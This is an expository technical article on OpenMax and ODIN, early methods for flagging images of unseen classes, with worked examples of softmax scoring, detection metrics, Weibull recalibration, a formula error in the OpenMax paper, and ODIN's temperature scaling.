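# OpenMax and ODIN: two early methods for detecting images of unseen classes

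## Why classifiers mislabel unseen classes, and how detectors are scored

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a list of classes fixed before training. It has no label for anything outside that list, so if someone uploads a selfie to a food classifier, the program labels it as some dish. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such pictures. An image is in-distribution if it comes from the classes and the source the network was trained on, and out-of-distribution if it comes from elsewhere. The out-of-distribution images discussed below mostly belong to classes that were not in the training data.

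OpenMax and ODIN are early post-hoc methods for detecting images of unseen classes, meaning that they work on a network that has already been trained. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to the network's output. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which slightly alters each image and flattens the network's probabilities before scoring the image. Both methods are meant to correct a weakness in softmax, the function that produces a classifier's final probabilities.

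### Softmax and the forced label

A network with three classes (airplane, cat and truck) computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class in every image. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. A photo of a cat might produce logits of 1 for airplane, 4.5 for cat and 2 for truck. The exponentials are 2.7, 90.0 and 7.4, which add up to about 100.1, so the probabilities are 3%, 90% and 7%.

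Given a photo of a dog, the same network might produce logits of 0.5, 3 and 1. The probabilities are then 7% airplane, 82% cat and 11% truck, so the network labels the dog a cat. The division forces the probabilities to sum to 1, so "82% cat" is at best the probability of a cat *given* that the picture shows an airplane, a cat or a truck. If all three logits were equal, each class would get a third and the program would still have to return one of them.

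Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the dog's logits does not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image with weak scores for every class can therefore have the same probabilities as an image with strong ones. The exponential in softmax also exaggerates small differences. Raising the dog's cat logit from 3 to 5 lifts the probability from 82% to 97%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of classifiers' false confidence to the exponential's fast growth.

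A dog can get a high cat logit because training favors features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, such as fur, and nothing in the training data rewards features that separate cats from dogs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on these three classes, using small photos from the CIFAR-10 collection, and then showed it dogs. The internal features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily. A detector that measured how far each image's features lay from those of the training images did barely better than chance.

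### A threshold on the softmax score

The obvious remedy is to reject images that the network classifies with low confidence. The softmax score measures this confidence as the largest of the class probabilities, which is 90% for the cat above and 82% for the dog. A rejection threshold of 85% would therefore accept the cat and reject the dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method as a baseline for later detectors. It needs no retraining or extra computation.

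In their tests, the softmax score was a bad estimate of confidence but a fairly good way to separate images of known classes from other images. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average score was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. Real digits tended to score even higher, so a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. When they gave photos of scenes to a network trained on CIFAR-10, the scenes averaged 72%, and a CIFAR-10 image outscored a scene about 95% of the time. In 2025, Li and colleagues still described the softmax score as highly competitive with more elaborate scores.

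"Fooling" images had already raised doubts about thresholds. These images mean nothing to a person, but a network assigns them to a class with near certainty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made them with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for each class. The algorithm picks one of these images at random, mutates it, and runs the result through the network. The mutated image replaces the current best for any class in which it scores higher. The researchers mutated either the individual pixels, which produces images like television static, or a small formula that computes a colour from each pixel's position, which produces regular patterns.

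In fewer than 50 generations, every evolutionary run on a digit classifier produced unrecognizable images that scored at least 99.99% for each digit. AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photos in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. The median score was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. Patterned images fooled it more easily, with a median score of 88% after 5,000 generations. That is close to the median for natural photographs, so a threshold strict enough to reject half of the patterned images would also reject roughly half of the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining the digit classifier with an extra class for fooling images. The retrained network recognized the old fooling images, but further evolution produced new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

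Bendale and Boult concluded that thresholding the softmax probability could not be enough. A class's probability keeps rising as its logit rises relative to the others, even when the image's overall pattern of logits is far from any in the training set. An image can therefore get a high score no matter how unusual it is.

Fooling images show that a meaningless image can get a high score, but they are little help in estimating how often an ordinary unseen object does. They come from a search aimed at the network, and a camera is unlikely to produce one by accident. Ordinary photographs provide better evidence. On networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that scores based on logits, including the softmax score, did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures. They also found the opposite error, in which ImageNet photos that contain several objects get low scores because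 more than one label fits, even though the photos are in-distribution. Boult and colleagues summarize the general point as "uncertain is not unknown" in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019).

### Two research traditions

OpenMax comes from open-set recognition. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues contrasted this with the usual "closed set" experiment, in which every class in the test also appears in training. An open-set system must both assign images of known classes to the right class and reject images of unknown ones. OpenMax does this in a single output, with one probability for each known class and one for "unknown".

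ODIN is a method for out-of-distribution detection, which Liang and colleagues treat as deciding whether or not an image came from the in-distribution. If the detector accepts an image, the network then labels the original image as usual, so adding ODIN doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection developed largely separately and test detectors differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes both approaches. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for example training on six of the ten digits and holding back the other four. They also discourage extra training data, because they want theoretical guarantees about unknown inputs. Out-of-distribution researchers treat one whole dataset as known and others as unknown, for example CIFAR-10 photos as known and pictures of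 house numbers as unknown. A second dataset may differ in camera, cropping or style as well as in its classes, and a detector can score better by using any of these differences.

Researchers disagree about whether the distinction runs deeper. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list OpenMax and ODIN under separate headings but regard the underlying task, for ordinary classifiers, as the same. Yang and colleagues agree. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, prefer to assign new classes to open-set recognition and changes of source or style to out-of-distribution detection. But when they ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test, methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. That seems reason enough to compare OpenMax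 and ODIN directly, provided they are scored the same way, which they were not in the original papers.

### AUROC, FPR and F-measure

A detector gives each image a score, and a rejection threshold turns the score into a decision. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate known (in-distribution) images from unknown (out-of-distribution) ones, without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. Suppose three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The known image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

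FPR at 95% TPR instead measures performance at a single threshold. Liang and colleagues count in-distribution images as positives, set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them, and report the share of out-of-distribution images it also accepts. Lower is better. The softmax score looks much weaker by this measure than by AUROC. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that detectors using the softmax score or one of three similar scores accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

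The meaning of "FPR at 95% TPR" depends on which images count as positives. OpenOOD, a shared test suite for detectors, counts out-of-distribution images as positives (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5*), as does *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, an influential 2018 paper. Under this convention, the metric is the share of *known* images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that papers report different metrics under this name, and that some never say which they use.

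The gap can be large. Suppose there are 100 known and 100 unknown images. Ninety of the unknown images score below every known image, and the other ten are confidently mislabelled and score above every known image.

| | Convention of Liang and colleagues | Convention of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | In-distribution images | Out-of-distribution images |
| Threshold | Accepts 95% of known images | Flags 95% of unknown images |
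| What FPR counts | Unknown images accepted | Known images flagged |
| FPR in the example | 10% | 100% |
| AUROC in the example | 90% | 90% |

The threshold must be higher than every known image's score to catch 95 of the unknown images, so the detector rejects every known image. Swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC, because the chance that a known image scores higher than an unknown one is the same as the chance that the unknown one scores lower. FPR figures from the ODIN paper should therefore never be compared directly with those from OpenOOD, but their AUROC figures can be, at least as far as the metric is concerned.

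The F-measure, which Bendale and Boult used for OpenMax, comes from the open-set side and takes the labels into account. In general it combines precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true positives found) into one number:

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Bendale and Boult count a known image with the correct label as a true positive, a known image with an incorrect label as a false positive, and an unknown or fooling image that the system accepts as known as a false negative. Most people would call that last case a false positive, but the F-measure is the same either way because its formula gives the two kinds of error equal weight.

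The classifier's ordinary mistakes on known images also lower the F-measure. The version of AlexNet that Bendale and Boult used labels about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. If every other known image counts as an error, a system that kept all of those right answers and rejected every unknown image would reach an F-measure of only about 0.73. Bendale and Boult preferred the F-measure to accuracy because its formula leaves out correct rejections, so a large number of easy rejections cannot inflate it.

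### When unknown images are rare

AUROC and FPR are based on rates within each group of images, so they don't depend on how common unknown images are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are unknown, and its detector accepts 95% of known images and only 5% of unknown ones, which would be an excellent result by the ODIN paper's measure. The detector flags 950 unknown images and 4,950 known ones, so only about 16% of its 5,900 alarms are correct.

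If there were equal numbers of known and unknown images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. With one unknown image for every five known ones, the ratio in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, 79% would be correct. Accuracy isn't a useful measure either, because the detector above is right on 95% of the 100,000 images, while one that never raised an alarm would be right on 99%.

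Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized this problem from the start, so alongside AUROC they reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does change with the share of unknown images. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detection in graph data, also notes that AUROC can look too optimistic when out-of-distribution cases are rare. In the example, a detector that still catches 950 unknown images could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of the known ones if half of its alarms are to be right.

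## How OpenMax recalibrates the activation vector

OpenMax replaces the softmax step of a trained network. Before turning the logits into probabilities, it measures how far the image's full list of logits is from those of training images in the highest-scoring classes. If the distance is unusually large, OpenMax lowers those classes' logits and adds the removed amount to a new "unknown" entry. Bendale and Boult split the procedure into Algorithm 1, which runs once after training, and Algorithm 2, which runs on every new image.

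### Algorithm 1: a distance model for each class

Bendale and Boult call the list of logits an activation vector. In AlexNet, it comes from a layer named FC8 and has 1,000 entries, one per ImageNet class. They call FC8 the penultimate layer because softmax follows it, but many later papers use that name for the layer *before* the logits. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues measured OpenMax's distances in that earlier layer and used them to revise the logits, so results published under the name "OpenMax" don't all come from the same method.

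The whole activation vector is useful because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photo of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks, other large fish and whales, while those for birds and baseballs stay low. Bendale and Boult hypothesized that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern like this. A fooling image can have a very high baseball logit, but the search that produced it did nothing to match the other 999 logits to those of real baseballs.

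For each class, Algorithm 1 computes the mean activation vector of the training images that the network labels correctly. It then measures each of those images' distance from the mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the η largest distances, where η is the tail size. In the data that Bendale and Boult released with their code, AlexNet correctly labels 1,224 of the 1,300 training images in one class, and the fit uses the 20 farthest from the mean. AlexNet processes ten crops of every image, so each class has ten means and ten fits.

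The distance combines Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Cosine distance alone would miss some outliers, because a vector ten times as long as the mean but pointing in the same direction has a cosine distance of zero from it.

Suppose a network has three classes and we use only Euclidean distance. If the mean activation vector for class 1 is (11, 6, −2) and a new image has logits (6, 2, 1), the absolute differences are 5, 4 and 3, so the distance is √(25 + 16 + 9), or about 7.1. The image is far from the mean even though class 1 has the highest logit in both vectors.

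The fitted Weibull distribution turns this distance, d, into a probability:

W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ) for d above τ, and 0 otherwise

The parameter τ shifts the curve, λ stretches it and κ sets its shape. With τ = 1, λ = 4 and κ = 2, a distance of 7.1 gives a Weibull probability of about 0.9, and a distance of 1.6 gives about 0.02.

*Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020), which applies OpenMax to sound recordings, interprets W as the probability that the largest distance in the known class is smaller than the new input's. A value of 0.9 corresponds to a distance well above the 90th percentile of the whole class, because the curve describes only the tail. In the class with 1,224 correctly labelled images, a new image whose distance exceeds 90% of the 20 tail distances is farther from the mean than all but about two of the 1,224.

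### Why extreme value theory suggests a Weibull distribution

Extreme value theory studies the largest and smallest values in a sample, much as the central limit theorem deals with averages. If the largest of n independent values from one distribution, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as n grows, that limit belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. The Weibull family arises only when the values have an upper limit. Distances between activation vectors have an upper limit because pixel values are bounded and a fixed network can produce only a bounded range of logits from them. The theory is attractive for outlier detection because it suggests a shape for the tail of the distances without requiring a model of the rest.

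However, the theorem does not quite apply to OpenMax. It concerns the maxima of many separate samples, whereas Algorithm 1 fits the 20 largest values of a single sample. A related theorem for values above a high threshold leads to a different family, the generalized Pareto distribution. Also, the limit for maxima of bounded values is a mirror image of the ordinary Weibull distribution and has a fixed upper bound. The formula above is the ordinary version, which has a lower bound at τ and no upper bound.

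*The Distribution Family of Similarity Distances* uses a separate argument to derive a Weibull distribution for the distances from one feature vector to others, assuming the feature values are correlated and differ in their distributions. But that result covers a standard family of distances that excludes OpenMax's mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance, and it describes all the distances rather than just the tail. The Weibull distribution is therefore best seen as a flexible curve with some theoretical motivation, and how well it fits a given network's distances has to be tested.

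### Algorithm 2: moving activation to "unknown"

For a new image, Algorithm 2 ranks the classes by logit and revises the logits of the top α classes. The class at rank i has a weight of (α − i)/α, so the leading class can lose the largest share of its logit. Bendale and Boult expected the Weibull probability to be meaningful only for the first few ranks. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018), which builds on OpenMax, calls the weights a "heuristic calibrator".

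Let v be a class's logit and W the Weibull probability for the image's distance from that class's mean. In the form that matches the method's stated purpose, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes a discount factor for each of the top α classes: ω = 1 − (α − i)/α × W.
2. It multiplies each of these classes' logits by its factor, giving ω × v.
3. It adds up the removed amounts, (1 − ω) × v, to get the logit for "unknown".
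4. It applies softmax to all N + 1 entries.
5. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below the rejection threshold.

Suppose α = 3 and the image with logits (6, 2, 1) lies far from the means of both leading classes, with a Weibull probability of 0.9 for each.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 2 | 1 | – |
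| Softmax probability | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 | – |
| Rank weight | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
| Weibull probability | 0.9 | 0.9 | any | – |
| Discount factor | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | – |
| Revised logit | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 4.2 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.79 |

The logits still add up to 9, but the logit for "unknown" is now 4.2, which gives it the highest probability, 0.79. Softmax would have labelled the image class 1 with a probability of 0.976.

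Now suppose that class 1's training images had instead produced logits close to (6, 2, 1), so that the Weibull probability for class 1 is only 0.02. The revised logits are 5.92, 1.4 and 1, and "unknown" gets a logit of 0.68. Class 1 keeps a probability of about 0.98. The Weibull probability for class 2 is still 0.9. This is not a problem, since an ordinary image of class 1 may well lie far from the mean of class 2.

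The amounts subtracted from the runners-up can add up, though, and make OpenMax reject an image that fits its leading class perfectly. Suppose the leading class has a logit of 6 and a Weibull probability of 0, nine other classes each have a logit of 2 and a Weibull probability of 0.9, and α is 10. Softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.86. OpenMax subtracts a total of about 6.5 from the runners-up's logits and assigns it to "unknown". This is more than the leading class's 6, so "unknown" gets a probability of 0.60 and OpenMax rejects the image.

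OpenMax can also change the order of the known classes, because the class with the highest logit has the largest rank weight. With α = 3 and Weibull probabilities of 0.9 for both classes, logits of 6 and 5 become 2.4 and 3.5. In one failure that Bendale and Boult show, softmax correctly labels a police van with a probability of 0.65, but OpenMax labels it an ambulance.

OpenMax's second reason to reject an image is a low top probability, which catches some images that the distance model misses. Some unseen objects produce activation vectors fairly close to a known class's mean but with weak logits overall, for example because the object is small in the picture. Tests that need a graded score instead of a decision can use the "unknown" entry, as in pytorch-ood, an open-source library of detectors.

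### The error in the printed formula

Line 3 of Algorithm 2, as Bendale and Boult printed it in the preprint, has a different discount factor:

ω = 1 − (α − i)/α × exp(−(‖x − τ‖ / λ)^κ)

The exponential here equals 1 − W, where W is the Weibull probability. It is close to 1 for an image near the class mean and close to 0 for a distant one, so the printed formula heavily discounts typical images and barely changes distant ones. The formula also subtracts τ from the image's vector, x, whereas the accompanying text describes the distance between x and the class mean.

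The 2016 conference version has the same line. In both versions, however, the text describes the algorithm as using the Weibull cumulative distribution function (CDF), W. *Advanced Vision Transformers and Open-Set Learning for Robust Mosquito Classification* (2024) gives the full CDF, including the "1 −" that line 3 lacks.

Later descriptions support the version in the text. Salehi and colleagues, who reprint the algorithm in their survey, explain that the "unknown" logit should be high when the discount factors are small. *OpenClinicalAI* (2021), a paper on medical diagnosis, prints the corrected factor with Bendale and Boult's rank weights. *OpenNet*, the code Hassen and Chan wrote for a 2020 paper on open-set recognition, uses the same correction. It calls the Weibull-fitting library from Bendale and Boult's released package and multiplies each logit by 1 − weight × W.

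*OpenNet*, however, uses the rank weights (α + 1 − i)/α, which for α = 3 are 1, 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The table below applies each version to the logits (6, 2, 1), with a Weibull probability of 0.9 for classes 2 and 3.

| Version | Class 1 far from its mean (W = 0.9) | Class 1 near its mean (W = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected formula, printed weights | Unknown 0.79, class 1 0.13 | Unknown 0.01, class 1 0.98 |
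| Formula as printed | Unknown 0.01, class 1 0.96 | Unknown 0.75, class 1 0.11 |
| Corrected formula, *OpenNet* weights | Unknown 0.99, class 1 0.002 | Unknown 0.01, class 1 0.97 |

Implementing line 3 as printed would produce a detector that accepts the outlier and rejects the typical image. The difference in rank weights between the paper and *OpenNet* matters less, especially when α is large. At α = 10, the leading class's weight is 0.9 in the paper and 1 in *OpenNet*. At α = 1, the paper's weight is 0, so OpenMax would revise nothing, while *OpenNet*'s weight is still 1.

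### What happens to negative logits

Multiplying a positive logit by a number between 0 and 1 lowers it, but multiplying a negative logit by the same number raises it toward zero. The amount removed from a negative logit is also negative, so adding it to the "unknown" score lowers that score.

Subtracting 7 from every logit in the example gives (−1, −5, −6). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so class 1 still has a probability of 0.976. With Weibull probabilities of 0.9, OpenMax raises the first two logits to −0.4 and −3.5 and gives "unknown" a logit of −0.6 − 1.5 = −2.1. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.15, compared with 0.79 before the subtraction, and class 1 gets 0.81.

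OpenMax's output depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not fix. If two networks are identical except that one's logits are all 7 lower, they make the same softmax predictions. An image's activation vector is also the same Euclidean distance from each class mean in both networks, because the means shift by the same amount. OpenMax could still reject the image with one network and accept it with the other.

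The problem is probably smaller for a network with 1,000 classes, where OpenMax with α = 10 revises only the ten highest logits. In a network with ten classes, the same setting revises every logit, including those that are well below zero when the network is confident.

### Open space risk and Theorem 1

Bendale and Boult also wanted a formal guarantee that softmax lacks. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues had defined open space risk as the risk of assigning a known label to something far from the training data. They expressed it as a ratio:

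open space risk = volume far from the training data that the classifier assigns to the class / total volume that it assigns to the class

Their definition does not specify how to measure distance or in what space. Bendale and Boult chose the space of activation vectors. Softmax works poorly in this space because a class's probability keeps rising with its logit, so the region it assigns to the class is unbounded.

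A compact abating probability avoids this. It is abating because the probability of belonging to the class falls as an input moves away from the training data, and compact because the inputs above a given probability threshold fit inside a bounded region. Cosine distance alone cannot bound the region, since vectors that point in the same direction are at zero distance from each other, however long they are.

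Theorem 1 states that a network with OpenMax in place of softmax is an open-set recognition function, meaning that it limits open space risk. The proof is short:

1. The Weibull probability rises steadily with an input's distance from the class mean.
2. It therefore provides the basis for a compact abating probability.
3. OpenMax's output is a weighted, monotonic transformation of the Weibull probability, so it preserves the order.
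4. Two theorems from the same researchers' earlier work on open-world recognition then imply that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk in activation space.

The proof contains the same reversal as line 3. In the proof, 1 − ω falls with distance, which is true of the printed formula. In the corrected version, ω falls with distance, so 1 − ω rises.

With that correction, the argument works when the revised logits are positive. Far from the mean, W approaches 1, so the leading class keeps only 1/α of its logit and at least (α − 1)/α goes to "unknown". With α = 10, the split is one tenth to nine tenths, but with α = 2 it is even.

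Step 3 fails when logits can be negative. For example, an activation vector of (6, −20, −20) may lie so far from every class mean that all the Weibull probabilities are effectively 1. With α = 3, OpenMax then lowers the leading logit to 2. The "unknown" logit gains 4 from class 1 but loses about 6.7 through class 2, leaving it at about −2.7, so class 1 gets a probability of 0.99. Lowering the two negative logits further moves the vector farther from the training data, yet brings the probability of class 1 closer to 1. The theorem therefore needs a condition missing from the proof, such as that the revised logits be nonnegative.

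### What the theorem leaves out

Even with such a condition, Theorem 1 applies only to activation space. It does not bound the set of images that OpenMax accepts, because a network can map very different images to nearly the same activation vector. Bendale and Boult argue that a fooling image would need the right relative scores for all the other classes. This requirement makes such images harder to construct but does not rule them out.

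The theorem doesn't predict what share of unknown images OpenMax will catch either, because it makes no assumption about which ones will turn up or how often. A bounded region can also be very large, and a system that rejected every image would be useless but still satisfy the theorem's requirement.

The guarantee does not cover unseen classes whose activation vectors lie near those of a known class. Bendale and Boult show a photo of a subway train, a class absent from AlexNet's training data. Softmax classified it as a streetcar with a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax raised that probability to 0.64. Bendale and Boult regard such mistakes as unavoidable and expect OpenMax to miss most unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones.

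Recalibration cannot fully solve this problem. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that OpenMax does not improve the network's features, and Bisgin and colleagues make the same point about post-processing in general. If the network has learned features that mix known and unknown classes, as with the cats and dogs in the earlier example, the distances overlap too. This limits OpenMax more than any flaw in the proof, because a deployed classifier is likely to encounter images like those of subway trains and unfamiliar dogs.

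### One mean per class

OpenMax also assumes that a single point can represent each class. Suppose half of a class's training images have a second logit of 8 and the other half have 0, with all other logits the same. The mean is 4, and every training image lies 4 away from it. OpenMax would treat a new image with a second logit of 4 as typical of the class, even though no training image resembles it. This happens because a region around the mean that includes both groups also includes the empty space between them.

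Bendale and Boult used one mean per class for simplicity, and argued that it could be enough for different views of an object. A shark with its jaws open looks very different from one seen from the side, but if the network has learned to recognize sharks from any angle, both images should activate related classes in much the same pattern. They were less confident that one mean could cover different contexts. A baseball on a desk may activate different related classes from one that a pitcher is throwing, and they suggested that with several means per class, OpenMax might wrongly reject fewer known images.

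Using several means would still leave some weaknesses in the model. *COSTARR* (2025), which presents a newer open-set method, criticizes OpenMax for ignoring the information about each class in the classifier's weights, the numbers that turn the network's features into logits.

### MetaMax: dropping the means and distances

In *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2023) removed the means. They were concerned that when training data are scarce, the few largest distances may misrepresent the class. MetaMax models the logits directly. For each class, it deletes the class's own logit from each training image's activation vector. It then pools the remaining logits, called non-match scores, and fits a Weibull distribution to the highest of them. With six known classes, each image supplies five values for the pool, compared with one distance in OpenMax.

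For a new image, MetaMax goes through the top-ranked classes much as OpenMax does, but it evaluates each Weibull distribution at the class's logit instead of at a distance. It also skips the class with the highest logit, so it moves activation to "unknown" only from the other top-ranked classes. The printed formula again has exp(−…) where the text describes the CDF.

To justify dropping the distances, Lyu and colleagues plotted activations for a network trained on photos of house numbers. The distance from the mean of class 4 rose with the logit for class 3. They concluded that non-match scores already contain much of the information in the distances.

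Bendale and Boult had considered modelling each class's score separately, as MetaMax does, but rejected the idea because fooling images can have high scores while lying far from the training data. Such a model is not a compact abating probability, so Theorem 1 does not apply to MetaMax.

Skipping the leading class also limits the score MetaMax can give "unknown". For the logits (6, 2, 1) with three classes under revision, "unknown" can receive at most a third of class 2's logit, or about 0.67, and class 1 keeps a probability of 97% to 98% whatever the Weibull distributions return. "Unknown" can win only when several runners-up have high logits, so MetaMax's decisions depend mainly on ambiguity between known classes. An unseen object that strongly resembles just one known class would usually be assigned to that class.

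Lyu and colleagues nevertheless report higher F-measures for MetaMax than for OpenMax on three kinds of network. They also found that MetaMax's performance hardly depends on how many scores go into the fit. On CIFAR-10, changing that number from 2 to 30 moved the AUROC by about 0.01 percentage points. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it would also occur if the Weibull distributions had little influence on how MetaMax ranks images.

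## How ODIN uses temperature and a small change to the image

ODIN needs only the trained network and three settings: a temperature (T), a perturbation size (ε) and a rejection threshold. Unlike OpenMax, which stores a mean and a fitted Weibull distribution for every class, it stores nothing about the training data. The temperature and the pixel changes widen the gap between the softmax scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

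### The procedure

For each image, ODIN does the following:

1. It runs the image through the network, divides every logit by T and applies softmax. The largest probability is the score.
2. It computes the gradient of the logarithm of this score with respect to the pixels, meaning how fast the log score would change if each pixel value changed.
3. It moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score.
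4. It runs the altered image through the network and computes the largest softmax probability, again at temperature T.
5. It accepts the image as in-distribution if this second score is above the rejection threshold, and otherwise flags it.

Step 3 can be written as

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient)

where the sign is +1, −1 or 0. Liang and colleagues adapted this step from an attack on classifiers that shifts pixels to *lower* the score of the correct label until the network makes a mistake. ODIN moves the pixels the other way. It doesn't need to know the correct label, because it raises the score of whichever class the network already prefers.

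ODIN uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, ε. The change is too small to see. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step is about 0.004. This is the largest ε that Liang and colleagues tried. In most tests of one CIFAR-10 network, they used 0.0014, about a third of a step.

ODIN needs two forward passes through the network (steps 1 and 4) and one backward pass (step 2), which computes the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The plain softmax score needs one forward pass. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, so ODIN needs about three times as much computation as the plain softmax score. With ε = 0, the image stays the same and one forward pass is enough. Liang and colleagues used that setting for their network trained on handwritten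 digits.

The first forward pass also gives the usual label for the original image, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest.

### A pair of images that changes order

Suppose a network has four classes: dog, cat, car and truck. A photo of a dog produces the logits (10, 8, 0, 0), because dogs look much more like cats than like vehicles. An image of an object from an unseen class produces (6, 2, 2, 2). The table shows the softmax score of each image at several temperatures, with the pixels unchanged.

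| Temperature | Dog (10, 8, 0, 0) | Unseen object (6, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.948 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.711 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 100 | 0.2639 | 0.2576 |
| 1000 | 0.25138 | 0.25075 |

At T = 1, the unseen object has a higher score than the dog, so any threshold that rejects the object also rejects the dog. Above about T = 1.9, the dog has the higher score. As T rises, both scores approach 1/4, the value for four equally likely classes. At T = 1000, a threshold must lie between 0.25075 and 0.25138 to separate the two. This narrow gap doesn't make detection worse, because detection depends only on the order of the scores, but the threshold must be set to several decimal places.

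### Why the order flips

The softmax score depends only on how far the top logit is ahead of each of the others. Call this lead Δᵢ for class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the top class's exponential gives

score = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δᵢ / T))

with the sum running over the other N − 1 classes. The dog's leads are 2, 10 and 10, and the unseen object's are 4, 4 and 4.

At T = 1, the closest rival dominates the sum. For the dog, the cat logit contributes exp(−2), or 0.135, while the two vehicles together contribute less than 0.0001, so the dog's large leads over car and truck barely affect its score. The unseen object gets the higher score because its three leads of 4 contribute only 0.055 in total.

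At a high temperature, Δᵢ/T is small and a Taylor expansion gives a good approximation to each exponential:

exp(−Δᵢ / T) ≈ 1 − Δᵢ/T + Δᵢ²/(2T²)

Liang and colleagues define U1 as the average of the leads and U2 as the average of their squares. Adding up the approximations gives

1 / score ≈ N − ((N − 1) / T) × (U1 − U2 / (2T))

The score therefore rises with U1 and falls with U2, and a higher temperature reduces the influence of U2. The dog has a U1 of 22/3, or 7.33, and a U2 of 68. The unseen object has a U1 of 4 and a U2 of 16. At T = 1000, the expression in the last bracket is 7.30 for the dog and 3.99 for the object, so the dog scores higher.

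The approximation works only when T is large compared with the leads. For this pair, it puts the change of order at T = 7.8 instead of the correct 1.9. It explains how ODIN behaves at T = 1000, but finding the behaviour at T = 1 requires the exact formula.

Whether a high temperature helps depends on the logits that real images produce. Liang and colleagues measured U1 and U2 on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that in-distribution images tended to have a larger U1. Among images with about the same U1, in-distribution images also tended to have a larger U2, which lowers their scores at moderate temperatures. Since U2 equals U1² plus the variance of the leads, a larger U2 at the same U1 means that the leads are more uneven.

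They suggest that this happens because some training classes share features and others don't. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photo of a dog had a cat logit close to its dog logit, while the logits for car and truck were much lower. An image from another collection had one large logit and nine others close to one another. The four-class example above is modeled on these two images. A high temperature removes the penalty for having one other logit close to the largest, which helps photos of dogs because dogs resemble cats.

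Raising the temperature can also make detection worse. Suppose an unseen animal resembles three known classes and produces the logits (13, 12, 12, 0), while a known image produces (6, 2, 2, 2). At T = 1 their scores are 0.576 and 0.948, so the known image correctly scores higher. But the unseen animal has a U1 of 5 and the known image has a U1 of 4, so at T = 1000 the unseen animal scores higher.

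### Proposition 1: the limit at high temperature

According to Proposition 1 in the ODIN paper, when ε is 0 and T grows without limit, the detection error approaches a constant that depends only on U1 and on the two groups of images. This error is the average of two rates, the share of in-distribution images rejected and the share of out-of-distribution images accepted, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

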